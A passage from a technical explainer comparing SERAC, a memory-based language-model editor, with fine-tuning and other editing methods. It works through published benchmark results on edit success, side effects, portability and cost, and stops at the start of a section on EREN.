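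Suppose the Messi question has a squared distance of 0.2 from the Messi edit, 5 from the prime minister edit and 6 from the HCN edit. The scores are $e^{-0.2} \approx 0.82$, $e^{-5} \approx 0.007$ and $e^{-6} \approx 0.002$. The highest score is above 0.5, so SERAC passes the Messi edit and the question to the counterfactual model, which answers "No", a word that appears nowhere in the edit. A system that only returned stored answers would have replied "Paris Saint-Germain".

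For the question about the sky, suppose the nearest edit is at a squared distance of 4. Its score is $e^{-4} \approx 0.02$, so the question goes to the base model, which answers "Rayleigh scattering", as it would have before any edits.

A question such as "Where did Messi grow up?" is riskier. If its squared distance from the Messi edit were 0.6, the score would be 0.55, and SERAC would send the question to the counterfactual model, which would answer using an edit about football clubs. SERAC would not use the base model's answer, which may well have been right.

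### How the two networks learn

Training needs a set of example edits, each with some questions inside its scope and some outside. Mitchell and colleagues trained the two networks separately. The classifier minimises

$$\ell(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log g_\phi(z, x_{\text{in}}) + \log\left(1 - g_\phi(z, x_{\text{out}})\right)\right]$$

where $x_{\text{in}}$ is an in-scope question for the edit $z$, $x_{\text{out}}$ is an out-of-scope one, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the training examples. If the classifier gives the in-scope question a score of 0.9 and the other one 0.2, the loss is $0.11 + 0.22 = 0.33$. If it gives the out-of-scope question 0.99, that term alone is 4.6, so confident mistakes are expensive.

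The counterfactual model minimises

$$\ell(\psi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\psi(y_{\text{in}} \mid z, x_{\text{in}})\right]$$

which is the usual loss for writing the correct answer $y_{\text{in}}$, given the edit and an in-scope question. It never sees an out-of-scope question during training, so it learns to assume that the edit is relevant. This helps it to use what it reads, but it also means that the counterfactual model cannot correct a mistake by the classifier. When Mitchell and colleagues gave it out-of-scope questions, it answered only 12.3% of the easy ones and 4.2% of the hard ones correctly.

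Neither of SERAC's training losses involves the base model, so SERAC can be trained once and attached to other models. The same editor kept edit success above 0.99 and drawdown below 0.01 on the ordinary question-answering test with T5 base models of several sizes. MEND and ENN have to be fitted again for each new model. Direct fine-tuning has no editor to fit, but the edits have to be repeated on each model.

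### Why the order of edits doesn't matter

In Lin's code, making an edit appends its text to the list and, with the embedding classifier, also stores its vector. Each edit's score depends only on that edit and the question, so the order in which edits were added doesn't change which one scores highest, apart from exact ties. Adding 75 edits one at a time therefore produces the same editor as adding them all together. Among the methods they compared for making many edits, Mitchell and colleagues could give this guarantee only for SERAC.

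This is an advantage over fine-tuning, but it causes trouble when the same fact changes twice. Suppose someone stores "Who is the UK PM? Keir Starmer" in 2024 and adds "Who is the UK PM? Andy Burnham" in 2026. Both entries match the question, and SERAC uses whichever scores higher, even if it is the old one. An operator has to find and delete the Starmer entry, whereas further fine-tuning on the new answer would normally overwrite the old one.

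### The four tests

The simplest test in the 2022 paper, QA, uses zsRE's rephrased and randomly drawn questions.

Mitchell and colleagues also built a harder version, QA-hard, which adds true-or-false questions and questions about facts that follow from the edit. In one example, the edit gives the class of the ship USS Lawrence (DD-8) as "Gearing-class destroyer". The in-scope question is a true-or-false question about whether the ship was a Paulding-class destroyer, and the out-of-scope question is about the class of a different ship, USS Sumner.

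The hard out-of-scope questions in QA-hard were sampled from those ranked 51st to 100th in similarity to the edited question. The 50 most similar were skipped because they might include rephrasings. This was sensible, but it probably also removed many of the most confusing questions, so QA-hard is still easier than it could be.

The fact-checking test comes from VitaminC, a dataset of claims and evidence from Wikipedia revisions. Each edit is a piece of evidence, and the model has to label a claim either true or false. In one example, the evidence is that Idaho had 50 confirmed coronavirus cases on 23 March 2020, and the claim is that it had fewer than 70 cases before 24 March. The base model is BERT-base.

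The last test covers 15,989 topics, and each edit specifies the attitude a small chatbot should take toward a topic. For example, one edit consists of the topic "vaccines" and the sentiment "positive". Fine-tuning cannot use such an edit directly, because the edit contains no example of a desired answer.

### Results with ten edits

Mitchell and colleagues applied ten edits at once in the question-answering and fact-checking tests. They compared SERAC with MEND, ENN and three simpler methods, including direct fine-tuning of the feed-forward layers in the last few blocks with the Adam optimiser. They did not test projected fine-tuning, though they cite Zhu and colleagues' work on it. The method is not in their results or on the list of methods they published with their code.

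The lookup baseline works like Zhu and colleagues' lookup table and returns the stored answer word for word. Retrieve-and-prompt uses the same type of scope classifier as SERAC but puts the retrieved edit before the question and lets the base model answer.

| Test and score | Fine-tuning | Lookup | Retrieve-and-prompt | MEND | ENN | SERAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA, edit success | 0.572 | 0.944 | 0.487 | 0.823 | 0.786 | 0.986 |
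| QA, drawdown | 0.054 | 0.051 | 0.030 | 0.187 | 0.354 | 0.009 |
| QA-hard, edit success | 0.321 | 0.515 | 0.278 | 0.478 | 0.509 | 0.913 |
| QA-hard, drawdown | 0.109 | 0.132 | 0.027 | 0.255 | 0.453 | 0.028 |
| Fact-checking, edit success | 0.601 | 0.565 | 0.627 | 0.598 | 0.594 | 0.877 |
| Fact-checking, drawdown | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.021 | 0.042 | 0.051 |

On ordinary questions, SERAC's edit success was 41 points higher than fine-tuning's. Out of 1,000 unrelated questions, fine-tuning would change about 54 answers and SERAC about nine. On QA-hard, SERAC's lead in edit success grew to 59 points, and fine-tuning changed nearly four times as many answers to questions the edits shouldn't affect.

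Two things limit what can be concluded from the 0.572. Edit success in this paper counts rephrased questions, so fine-tuning may have learned the exact edited questions and failed on other wordings, as Meng and colleagues' limited version of fine-tuning did on CounterFact. The result also comes from a single learning rate. More training would probably have raised both fine-tuning's edit success and its drawdown, as the 2020 tests on BERT suggest. The comparison would have been more informative if the paper had reported both measures across the full range of settings.

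The lookup baseline did almost as well as SERAC on the easy questions, which suggests that a simple editor can handle plain zsRE. The baseline's edit success fell to 0.515 on QA-hard because the right answer there often differs from the stored answer, as when it is "False". Testing only on rephrasings would not have shown this difference.

Retrieve-and-prompt retrieves edits much as SERAC does, but it puts them in T5-large's prompt instead of using a counterfactual model. Its success on ordinary questions was only 0.487, which shows how much the counterfactual model contributes. T5-large had been trained to answer questions from memory, and having the right edit in the prompt evidently wasn't enough. A current model trained to follow instructions would very likely use the edit better, and later designs do replace SERAC's small counterfactual model with the large model itself.

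Fact-checking is the only test where SERAC had more side effects than fine-tuning, with a drawdown of 0.051 against 0.002. But fine-tuning had barely edited anything. With only two possible answers, an editor that does nothing still gets a good share of the claims right, and Mitchell and colleagues describe every method except SERAC as close to random chance. SERAC's edit success was 28 points higher than fine-tuning's, which is worth the side effects if the edits matter, though someone who mainly needs the other answers to stay the same might still prefer the unedited model.

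In the chatbot test, which used five edits at a time, SERAC scored 0.991 and left the chatbot's responses on other topics unchanged. MEND, ENN and retrieve-and-prompt all scored about 0.5, roughly what an unedited chatbot would get. After the vaccine edit, a chatbot that had called vaccines dangerous consistently praised them. Mitchell and colleagues point out that governments could use the same technique for propaganda, and that SERAC would make this easier because it can be moved to new models without retraining.

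### Which component makes the mistakes

SERAC's design lets researchers trace an error to the classifier or to the counterfactual model. Mitchell and colleagues measured each one separately on QA-hard.

| Questions | Classifier accuracy | Counterfactual model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| In scope, easy | 98.5% | 99.6% |
| In scope, hard | 85.5% | 98.7% |
| Out of scope, easy | 99.6% | 12.3% |
| Out of scope, hard | 96.7% | 4.2% |

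To answer a hard in-scope question correctly, SERAC needs the classifier to recognize it as in scope and the counterfactual model to give the right answer. If the two kinds of error are independent, both happen in about $0.855 \times 0.987 = 84.4\%$ of cases. The classifier accounts for 14.5 of the 15.6 points lost. The same calculation gives 98.1% for easy questions, and an even mix of easy and hard would give 91.2%, close to the reported edit success of 0.913. A perfect counterfactual model would therefore hardly improve SERAC's result on this test.

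That conclusion applies to the type of reasoning in QA-hard, where the answer follows from the edit alone. Questions that also require another fact are harder for a small counterfactual model, and SERAC did poorly on them in later tests.

For fact-checking, the classifier accepted 90.9% of in-scope claims and rejected 99.3% of the easy out-of-scope claims, but only 70.6% of the hard ones. The hard ones can differ very little from the evidence. In one case, the evidence covers 1995 to 2018 and the claim covers 1995 to 2017.

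Cross-attention helps with such cases. With DistilBERT as the classifier, the two designs compared as follows:

| Classifier | QA-hard success | QA-hard drawdown | Fact-checking success | Fact-checking drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.921 | 0.029 | 0.792 | 0.247 |
| Cross-attention | 0.983 | 0.009 | 0.831 | 0.074 |

With the embedding classifier, SERAC changed about a quarter of the out-of-scope fact-checking answers, which would be unacceptable for most uses. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a fixed-length vector may not capture the difference between 105,000 and 111,000 deaths. They therefore used cross-attention for fact-checking in the main comparison and embeddings elsewhere. Replacing DistilBERT with the larger BERT-base made little difference. (The cross-attention scores for fact-checking here differ by a few points from those in the main comparison, so differences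 of that size shouldn't carry much weight.)

On QA-hard, cross-attention cut SERAC's failures on in-scope questions from about 8% to under 2% and its side effects by two thirds. The main comparison therefore understates what SERAC can do on QA-hard.

### From one edit to 75

The test on up to 75 edits covers only SERAC, MEND and ENN, on the ordinary question-answering task. Mitchell and colleagues trained each editor once with one edit at a time and once with ten, then tested all six versions on batches of 1, 5, 25 and 75 edits. The paper gives results for fine-tuning only at ten edits, so it contains no evidence on how fine-tuning and SERAC compare at 75.

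They plotted edit success minus drawdown. SERAC's score declined little up to 75 edits, while drawdown exceeded edit success for both MEND and ENN. *Update Any Language Model*, a summary of the paper on the DeepLearning.AI site, gives approximate values for SERAC and MEND:

| Editor | Starting score | Score at 75 edits |
|---|---|---|
| SERAC | 0.98 | about 0.90 |
| MEND | 0.64 | about −0.95 |

The starting scores match the differences in the ten-edit results ($0.986 - 0.009$ and $0.823 - 0.187$), so they probably describe ten edits, not one. A score of −0.95 means MEND got almost no edits right and changed nearly every unrelated answer. The same summary cites the SERAC paper as showing that fine-tuning also fails beyond about ten new facts, but the paper has no such result.

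MEND's collapse makes sense given how it combines edits. The gradient of the loss for one input to one weight matrix is the product of a column vector $\delta$ and a row vector $u^\top$. In their 2021 paper, Mitchell and colleagues trained small networks to turn these into better vectors, $\tilde\delta$ and $\tilde u$, and then to edit a matrix by

$$\tilde\nabla_W = \sum_i \tilde\delta_i\,\tilde u_i^\top$$

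MEND computes each term of the sum independently, then adds them all to the same matrix. Its edit success on this task was 0.89 with one edit and 0.823 with ten. Training on batches of ten might have taught MEND to produce terms that combine better, but this training didn't reliably help at 75 edits.

Fine-tuning may handle 75 edits better than MEND does, because it takes many steps and each step can correct damage that earlier steps did to other edits in the batch. FT-W, the weight-decay baseline in the MEMIT paper, outperformed MEND by a wide margin at 10,000 edits. MEND's curve is therefore a poor substitute for fine-tuning's.

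### Why a longer memory still causes errors

SERAC's score fell by about eight points as edits accumulated, even though its weights don't change. One likely reason is that each stored edit is another that SERAC could wrongly apply to an unrelated question.

Suppose that each edit wrongly captures a given unrelated question with probability $p$, independently of the others. The question escapes all $k$ edits with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one false capture is

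$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

For $p = 0.001$, this gives:

| Stored edits | Chance of at least one false capture |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 75 | 7.2% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |

This is an illustration, not a forecast for SERAC, but the value of $p$ has a basis in SERAC's results. Its drawdown with ten edits was 0.009, which corresponds to a $p$ of about 0.0009 because a false capture nearly always changes the answer. The formula predicts that drawdown will rise by about six points between ten and 75 edits. The observed combined score fell by about eight points, but that drop also includes failed edits, so the agreement may be partly luck.

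The figure for 1,000 edits is much less trustworthy, because real errors are correlated. A question about a footballer's club will tend to resemble many edits about footballers' clubs and few other edits. Suppose that 99% of unrelated questions are never captured because they resemble no stored edit, while each edit has a 10% chance of capturing any given question in the remaining 1%. The average $p$ is still 0.001, but with 1,000 edits only about 1% of unrelated questions go wrong, rather than 63%. The questions in that 1% are almost certain to go wrong, though, and they may be the ones that users of a heavily edited model ask.

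*Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* (Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues, 2025) found that shared words cause errors of this kind in editors that match questions by a model's internal representations. For an edit about the twin city of Pittsburgh, "The twin city of Portsmouth is" was often closer to the edit than "Pittsburgh is a twin city of". In a test on 500 CounterFact examples, an irrelevant prompt was closer to the edit than a true paraphrase in 46% of cases for T5-small and in about 10% for two larger models. SERAC trains its classifier to avoid this mistake, so its rate should be lower, but it still makes the mistake on the hard fact-checking claims.

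### Whether a stricter threshold would help

The 0.5 threshold suits training, which uses equal numbers of in-scope and out-of-scope questions. With a memory of 1,000 different facts, the classifier should reject at least 999 of the 1,000 comparisons for a typical question, so a score of 0.5 is much weaker evidence of a match than in training. To keep the chance of any false capture at 1% with 1,000 edits, $p$ would have to fall to about 0.00001 under the independence assumption.

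Raising the threshold lowers $p$ but also rejects more rephrasings of the edited questions. Rizwan and colleagues found this trade-off in their editor, which had nearly perfect locality but poor generalization when each edit applied only to questions very close to it. Increasing the allowed distance improved generalization but gradually lowered locality. To address this, they trained a projection that moves paraphrases closer to the edit and pushes similar but irrelevant prompts away, much as SERAC's classifier loss does.

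Another option is to require the best match to beat the runner-up by some margin. Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, tried this in INLAY, an editor that stores its edits in a table outside the model. With 400 sequential edits on GPT-2 XL, locality was 0.57 without a margin and 1.0 with a margin of 0.15. SERAC uses only the best score, so it cannot tell a clear match from a question that resembles many edits about equally. But a margin could make an editor reject a correct match when two stored edits are about the same fact, because neither would score well above the other.

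Rizwan and colleagues also ran SERAC itself on far more edits than the 2022 paper did. After 2,000 CounterFact edits, the average of edit success, locality and generalization was:

| Model | Fine-tuning | SERAC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.405 | 0.672 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.738 | 0.675 |

SERAC still gave the new answer to 99.2% of the edited prompts on Llama-2-7B and 94.7% on GPT-2 XL. It lost points on rephrased and irrelevant prompts, where the classifier matters most. The average score is safer to use than the individual scores, because the paper's text and table disagree in at least one row about which column holds locality. The T5-small results look like a copying error, because SERAC has identical scores on two different datasets and fine-tuning has the same scores on one of them. Even so, the results are a reason not to extend SERAC's nearly flat curve from 75 edits to thousands, and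 fine-tuning did better than SERAC on GPT-2 XL.

An editor can still work well with a large memory. In *HoReN*, Fang, Xie and Ran (2026) made 50,000 sequential zsRE edits to an eight-billion-weight Llama model and kept reliability, generalization and locality all above 89%. HoReN stores its edits in a codebook like GRACE's, but compares directions instead of distances and moves each question towards the stored edits before choosing one. It does this only once, because repeating the step until the question stopped moving would bring even unrelated questions close to a stored edit. Fang and colleagues did not test SERAC, and zsRE's unrelated questions are easy to tell apart from the edits. Still, the result suggests that the number of edits an editor can handle depends on how well it matches questions to edits, and that better matching can greatly increase that number.

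Testing for false captures requires questions to which no edit applies. Singh ran 1,689 questions from three editing datasets through every action that INLAY could take. Every question asked for an edited answer, so declining to use an edit was never the only correct choice, and a perfect router could not beat a fixed rule that always used an edit. When Singh removed the relevant edit from memory for half of the questions, declining became the only correct choice for 52 of them. SERAC's 2022 tests cover such cases by measuring drawdown. A high success score on edited questions alone is not evidence that false captures are rare, whatever the number of edits.

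### What SERAC costs to run

Mitchell and colleagues measured the time and memory for one answer with ten stored edits.

| Task | Base model | SERAC, out-of-scope question | SERAC, in-scope question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 87 ms, 2.96 GB | 92 ms, 3.47 GB | 31 ms, 3.46 GB |
| Fact-checking | 7 ms, 0.44 GB | 19 ms, 1.18 GB | 19 ms, 1.18 GB |
| Chatbot | 182 ms, 0.38 GB | 183 ms, 1.00 GB | 185 ms, 1.01 GB |

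On question answering, an unrelated question takes only 5 ms longer, and an edited one is faster because T5-small answers it instead of T5-large. On fact-checking, SERAC nearly triples both time and memory, because the base model is no larger than the networks SERAC adds and cross-attention must compare the claim with each edit. If the extra 12 ms grew in proportion to the number of edits, 1,000 edits would add 1.2 seconds per question, though a graphics processor can handle many comparisons in parallel.

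Each edit takes up about 3 KB, roughly the size of one DistilBERT vector, which has 768 numbers of four bytes. A thousand edits need about 3 MB and a million about 3 GB. SERAC's two networks use nearly all of its extra memory, and they need the same amount for one edit as for thousands. Fine-tuning adds no time or memory to answering, regardless of the number of edits.

### The limits that the authors name

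Before SERAC can apply any edits, someone has to build a training set of example edits. A company that wants to correct facts about its own products may have no such data, and a classifier trained on trivia questions might misjudge which questions each edit applies to. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) objects to the resources needed to train and run two additional models. The measurements above suggest that running them takes modest resources compared with a large base model, but they still have to be trained. Mitchell and colleagues also expect some tasks to need larger classifiers and counterfactual models than they used.

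"Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale" also warns that the memory grows without bound if editing never stops. At 3 KB per edit, inputs wrongly matched to edits and slow cross-attention would probably become problems long before storage did. The paper suggests periodically training a copy of the base model to imitate the whole system, edits included, and then emptying the memory, but leaves this for future work. Doing so would put the edits back into the weights, so it would need the same checks for damage to other facts as fine-tuning does.

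## Fine-tuning and SERAC on the same larger models: Yao and colleagues, 2023

The SERAC paper compared its editor with fine-tuning only at ten edits, and the largest base model in its comparison on facts had 770 million weights. Yao and colleagues, who presented their work at the EMNLP conference in December 2023, compared the two methods on T5-XL (three billion weights) and GPT-J (six billion). They also wrote new tests of how an edit affects answers beyond the edited question, and SERAC did badly on several of them.

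The edits came from zsRE and CounterFact. To measure locality on zsRE, Yao and colleagues used Natural Questions, a general question-answering set unrelated to the edits. They first fine-tuned T5-XL on that set so that it had answers worth preserving, but used GPT-J as released. On CounterFact, they measured locality with the harder questions about similar subjects.

For SERAC, they used DistilBERT as the scope classifier. The counterfactual model was T5-small for the T5-XL base model and a GPT-J-style model with 162 million weights for GPT-J. They trained SERAC on the datasets' training portions with default settings.

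Yao and colleagues label their fine-tuning baseline FT in some tables and FT-L in others. Both labels mean direct fine-tuning of one feed-forward matrix, and an appendix confirms that there was no limit on how much the weights could change. They say they trained the layers ROME identified, but they used layer 21, which the ROME paper had picked for its own fine-tuning baseline by trying different layers, not by tracing where GPT-J stores facts. They seem to have kept the same layer and settings for T5-XL, which has a different architecture, so the T5-XL scores probably understate what fine-tuning can do on that model. They did not test projected fine-tuning.

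### One edit at a time

The main results average over many single edits, with the model reset after each.

| Model and dataset | Method | Edit success | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-XL, zsRE | Fine-tuning | 20.71% | 19.68% | 89.01% |
| T5-XL, zsRE | SERAC | 99.80% | 99.66% | 98.13% |
| T5-XL, CounterFact | Fine-tuning | 33.57% | 23.54% | 72.72% |
| T5-XL, CounterFact | SERAC | 99.89% | 98.71% | 99.93% |
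| GPT-J, zsRE | Fine-tuning | 54.70% | 49.20% | 37.24% |
| GPT-J, zsRE | SERAC | 90.16% | 89.96% | 99.90% |
| GPT-J, CounterFact | Fine-tuning | 99.90% | 97.53% | 1.02% |
| GPT-J, CounterFact | SERAC | 99.78% | 99.41% | 98.89% |

SERAC scores better in every comparison except edit success on GPT-J with CounterFact, where fine-tuning leads by 0.12 points. However, after a single edit, the fine-tuned GPT-J gave a different answer to about 99 of every 100 questions about similar subjects. Yao and colleagues required the output to stay the same. Meng and colleagues used a less strict test, which required only that the old answer remain more probable than the new one, and found that 10.3% of cases passed after the same kind of fine-tuning on the same model.

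The 54.70% on zsRE is harder to explain. Training is supposed to continue until the loss on the edit is very low, and a model with a loss of 0.03 on the whole answer should nearly always give that answer. Either training often ran out of steps first, or the loss did not measure the whole answer. The second explanation would fit the problem described earlier, where the loss uses only the prediction right after the question and so cannot teach an answer of several words. The score may therefore reflect the implementation more than fine-tuning itself.

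SERAC's lowest edit success, 90.16%, is also on GPT-J with zsRE. The 162-million-weight model probably failed at times to write out the answer it had been given, whereas T5-small almost never failed in the same role. The classifier is probably not the cause, since one that had trouble recognising edits should do worse on rephrased questions, and rephrasing barely lowered the score (to 89.96%).

The same research group did test projected fine-tuning elsewhere. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *EasyEdit*, the paper on their editing toolkit, used "FT-L" for one-layer fine-tuning with an $L_\infty$ limit, so the label changed meaning within one group. On zsRE with Llama 2 (seven billion weights), they got:

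| Method | Edit success | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with a limit | 56.94% | 52.02% | 96.32% |
| SERAC | 99.49% | 99.13% | 100.00% |

Projected fine-tuning, the limited version, has far higher locality than the unlimited version on GPT-J and about the same edit success. The two versions were tested on different models, so this can't isolate the effect of the limit. However, the study directly compares projected fine-tuning with SERAC, which neither the 2020 nor the 2022 paper does. SERAC does better, mainly because more than 40% of the edits made with projected fine-tuning failed.

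### Up to 100 edits, together or in sequence

In the batch test, Yao and colleagues compared fine-tuning, SERAC, MEND and MEMIT. SERAC handled batches of up to 100 edits with no real loss in performance, while fine-tuning and MEND got worse quickly as the batch grew. Only MEMIT was tested on 1,000 edits, because the other three methods needed more memory than the researchers had.

That ceiling presumably arose because the code processed the whole batch at once. The methods themselves have little to do with it, since a stored SERAC edit takes about 3 KB, so 1,000 of them would fit easily, and fine-tuning can go through a large set of edits a few at a time. The result is a fair test of SERAC at 100 edits, but it doesn't show where SERAC starts to fail.

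*Learning to Edit*, which introduced an editor that trains the base model itself to use retrieved edits, took the comparison further. *Learning to Edit* (2024) includes a test on the chatbot task from the SERAC paper, where each edit specifies an attitude toward a topic. The base model was the chat version of Llama 2 with seven billion weights, and the scores are edit success:

| Method | 1 edit | 10 edits | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
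|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERAC | 62.75% | 60.72% | 56.46% | 50.06% |
| One-layer fine-tuning | 49.50% | 15.54% | 1.43% | 0.00% |

These edits concern sentiment, not facts, and Yao and colleagues deliberately chose a task unlike the training data. That probably explains why SERAC starts at 62.75% here but scored 0.991 in 2022, when it had been trained on this task. Its score falls gradually, by about 13 points as the number of edits grows a thousandfold, whereas fine-tuning loses two thirds of its score by the tenth edit.

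For the sequential test, Yao and colleagues chose methods that had done well on single edits: SERAC, MEND, ROME, MEMIT and T-Patcher, which adds a few new neurons to the model for each mistake it corrects. SERAC and T-Patcher, which leave the original weights unchanged, stayed stable. The three that change weights deteriorated, MEND by ten edits and ROME by 100, with MEMIT declining more slowly. The test did not include fine-tuning, though one of the side-effect tests below supports grouping it with the methods that deteriorated.

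SERAC's stability is expected from its design, and it has also held up in a quite different setting. *MedMKEB* (2025), a benchmark for editing medical models that read both images and text, scored edits after 10, 20, 50 and 100 further edits. Across five models, SERAC's edit success after 100 further edits was at most 1.6 points below its value after 10. However, success ranged from about 30% on one model to 94% on another, so on the weakest model most edits failed even though the rate was stable.

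### Questions that use the edited fact

High scores on rephrasings can hide an edit that works only as a memorised answer. Yao and colleagues therefore tested portability, and this is where SERAC did worst. On GPT-J the results were:

| Type of question | Fine-tuning | SERAC |
|---|---|---|
| Subject replaced by another name | 72.96% | 17.79% |
| Relation reversed | 8.05% | 1.30% |
| One further step | 1.34% | 5.53% |

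Yao and colleagues give an example of inferring a further fact from an edit. The edit changes the university that Watts Humphrey attended from Trinity College to the University of Michigan. The edited model should then give Ann Arbor, instead of Dublin, as the city where he lived as a student.

SERAC gave the requested answer to about 90% of rephrased zsRE questions, but to fewer than 20% of questions that used another name for the subject. Fine-tuning gave it to 72.96% of the questions with another name, though I wouldn't take that higher score as evidence of much understanding, for reasons given below.

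A model that gives the new answer to almost every question passes this test, because the right answer is the same as in the edit, but fails the other two, where the right answer is different. Fine-tuning's scores follow this pattern, and its locality scores on GPT-J confirm that it spread new answers to many unrelated questions.

On questions with one further step, both methods nearly always failed. Another of the paper's tables gives results for this type alone:

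| Model and dataset | Fine-tuning | SERAC | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-XL, zsRE | 1.34% | 4.75% | – | – |
| T5-XL, CounterFact | 1.50% | 0.58% | – | – |
| GPT-J, zsRE | 1.94% | 5.53% | 50.91% | 52.74% |
| GPT-J, CounterFact | 6.29% | 9.51% | 46.49% | 47.45% |

This table lists fine-tuning's 1.34% under T5-XL and gives 1.94% for GPT-J, so one of the two tables probably contains a copying error, though the difference is too small to matter. ROME and MEMIT did far better, so GPT-J can often draw a one-step inference from an edited fact when the edit changes the right part of the network.

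Yao and colleagues attribute SERAC's low portability to the accuracy of its classifier and the abilities of its additional model. The two causes combine in a simple way. Let $a$ be the share of these questions that the classifier accepts, $c$ the share of accepted questions that the counterfactual model gets right, and $b$ the share of rejected questions that the base model gets right. Then

$$\text{portability} = a\,c + (1-a)\,b$$

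The base model still answers according to the old fact, so $b$ should be close to zero, and a portability of 5.53% means that $a\,c$ is at most about 0.055. The score would be about the same if the classifier accepted 5.5% of the questions and the counterfactual model answered all of those correctly, or if the classifier accepted every question and the counterfactual model answered 5.5% of them correctly. The paper doesn't measure $a$ and $c$ separately, although Mitchell and colleagues did in 2022.

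High locality and low portability can both result from a classifier that accepts little besides close rephrasings. Such a classifier sends unrelated questions to the base model, which keeps locality high. But it also sends the base model the question about where Watts Humphrey lived as a student, and the base model answers "Dublin". In the extreme case, a classifier that rejected every question would give SERAC perfect locality and almost no portability.

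Training data may be part of the reason. If the classifier's in-scope examples were mostly rephrasings, training would not have taught it that an edit about a university affects a question about a city. On QA-hard, which covers facts that follow from an edit, the classifier accepted 85.5% of the hard in-scope questions. Better training examples could therefore raise $a$, but they might also reduce locality.

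To answer "Ann Arbor", a model has to know where the University of Michigan is. Yao and colleagues kept only questions for which both T5-XL and GPT-J appeared to know the linking fact, which made the test fair for methods that edit the base model. In SERAC, however, the small counterfactual model $c$ has to supply that fact, and nobody had checked whether it knew it.

One answer printed in *Learning to Edit* looks like a failure of this kind. The edit changes an award that Harrison Ford won to the I. I. Rabi Prize, and the question is which award Melissa Mathison's spouse won. SERAC's answer was that the passage did not specify the award. The classifier had apparently passed the edit to the counterfactual model, which did not connect Mathison with Ford.

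Later portability scores for SERAC are much higher. Wang and colleagues got 57.82% on zsRE with Llama 2, against 51.03% for fine-tuning with a limit. In *Learning to Edit*, SERAC scored between 56% and 79% on two chat models with seven billion weights, while one-layer fine-tuning scored between 20% and 49%. In *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that portability was low for every method but relatively good for SERAC, and they rated FT-M best overall.

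These higher numbers may be largely due to the scoring. In the results of Wang and colleagues, GRACE has a portability of 56.87% and a generalization of 0.43%. An editor that almost never applies its edits to rephrased questions is unlikely to apply them to questions that require reasoning from the edited facts, so a nearly unedited model must be able to score about 57% on the portability test. SERAC's 57.82% is barely above that baseline, and the limited fine-tuning is below it. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) later raised broader doubts about how the field scores answers.

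Yao and colleagues also say that these tests, like most of their side-effect tests, mainly used a single edit. With one edit in memory, SERAC never has to choose between edits, and no question can depend on more than one changed fact. SERAC's portability could well be lower with 100 edits, but the paper provides no way to estimate by how much.

### Other attributes, distracting text and other tasks

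Locality on ordinary datasets may miss some kinds of damage, so Yao and colleagues added three tests on GPT-J. The first tests another attribute of the edited subject. For example, after an edit that turns the basketball player Grant Hill into a footballer, the model should still name the same country as the one he represents. The second puts the edited statement before an unrelated prompt, as in "Windows 98 was a product of IBM. Windows Media Center, developed by". These two tests have 804 cases each. The third measures accuracy on PIQA, the set of two-choice physics questions, after 100 sequential CounterFact edits.

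| Test | Fine-tuning | SERAC | ROME | MEMIT | IKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other attributes | 12.88% | 99.50% | 78.94% | 86.78% | 84.13% |
| Distracting text | 9.48% | 39.18% | 50.35% | 60.47% | 66.04% |
| PIQA after 100 edits | 49.56% | 74.84% | 52.12% | 74.62% | 75.33% |

(IKE leaves the weights alone and puts the edited fact in the prompt.)

SERAC almost never disturbed the subject's other attributes, while fine-tuning changed most of them. When the prompt included distracting text, SERAC scored 39.18%, about 60 points below its ordinary locality on CounterFact and lower than ROME, MEMIT and IKE. This is probably because the prompt contains the edit almost word for word, so the classifier sends it to the counterfactual model, which answers "IBM". The problem matters in practice because people do mention one fact and then ask about another, and a classifier that processes the whole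 input as one text can't separate the question from the rest.

The PIQA result is the paper's only evidence on fine-tuning after a long sequence of edits. The fine-tuned model scored 49.56%, no better than guessing. Hugging Face's *GPT-J 6B* page lists 76.5% for the unedited model, so SERAC's 74.84% is close to the original. Some of the gap may come from differences in how the two tests were run, since SERAC can affect a PIQA question only if its classifier misclassifies the question as one about an edit.

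Even SERAC's strong result on other attributes may not carry over to other questions. On the version of zsRE used in *Learning to Edit*, SERAC's locality was only 30.23% on Llama 2 and 41.28% on Qwen, another chat model, compared with 71.12% and 87.70% for one-layer fine-tuning. On the two sets built from Wikidata facts, SERAC's locality was between 92% and 100%. SERAC leaves the model's weights unchanged, but this protects an answer only when the classifier passes the question to the base model, and how often it does so evidently depends heavily on the questions.

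### Seconds to edit and days to train

Once trained, SERAC was also the faster of the two. Yao and colleagues timed ten edits on GPT-J:

| Method | CounterFact | zsRE |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 35.94 s | 58.86 s |
| SERAC | 5.31 s | 6.51 s |
| MEND | 0.51 s | 0.52 s |
| ROME | 147.2 s | 183.0 s |

But training SERAC took more than 36 hours on three V100 graphics processors, compared with just over seven hours for MEND and none for fine-tuning. SERAC is about 5.2 seconds faster per edit than fine-tuning on zsRE, so it would take roughly 25,000 edits to make up for 36 hours of training. On CounterFact, it is about 3.1 seconds faster, so it would take about 42,000. Speed alone is therefore a poor reason to choose SERAC, unless one trained editor can serve many models.

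Which method edits faster can also change with the implementation. In *Learning to Edit*, ten zsRE edits on Llama 2 took 26.57 seconds with SERAC and 15.73 seconds with one-layer fine-tuning. Answering a question took about the same time with each, 1.45 and 1.41 seconds. Storing an edit in a list should take almost no time, so most of SERAC's editing time in both studies is probably software overhead.

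## Fine-tuning and retrieval at about a thousand edits: EREN and its successors

Yao and colleagues tested fine-tuning and SERAC on at most 100 edits. In *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied 1,024 edits to one model, one after another. They compared both methods with their own editor, EREN ("edit models by reading notes"). Like SERAC, EREN keeps its edits in an external memory, but the large model itself reads them.

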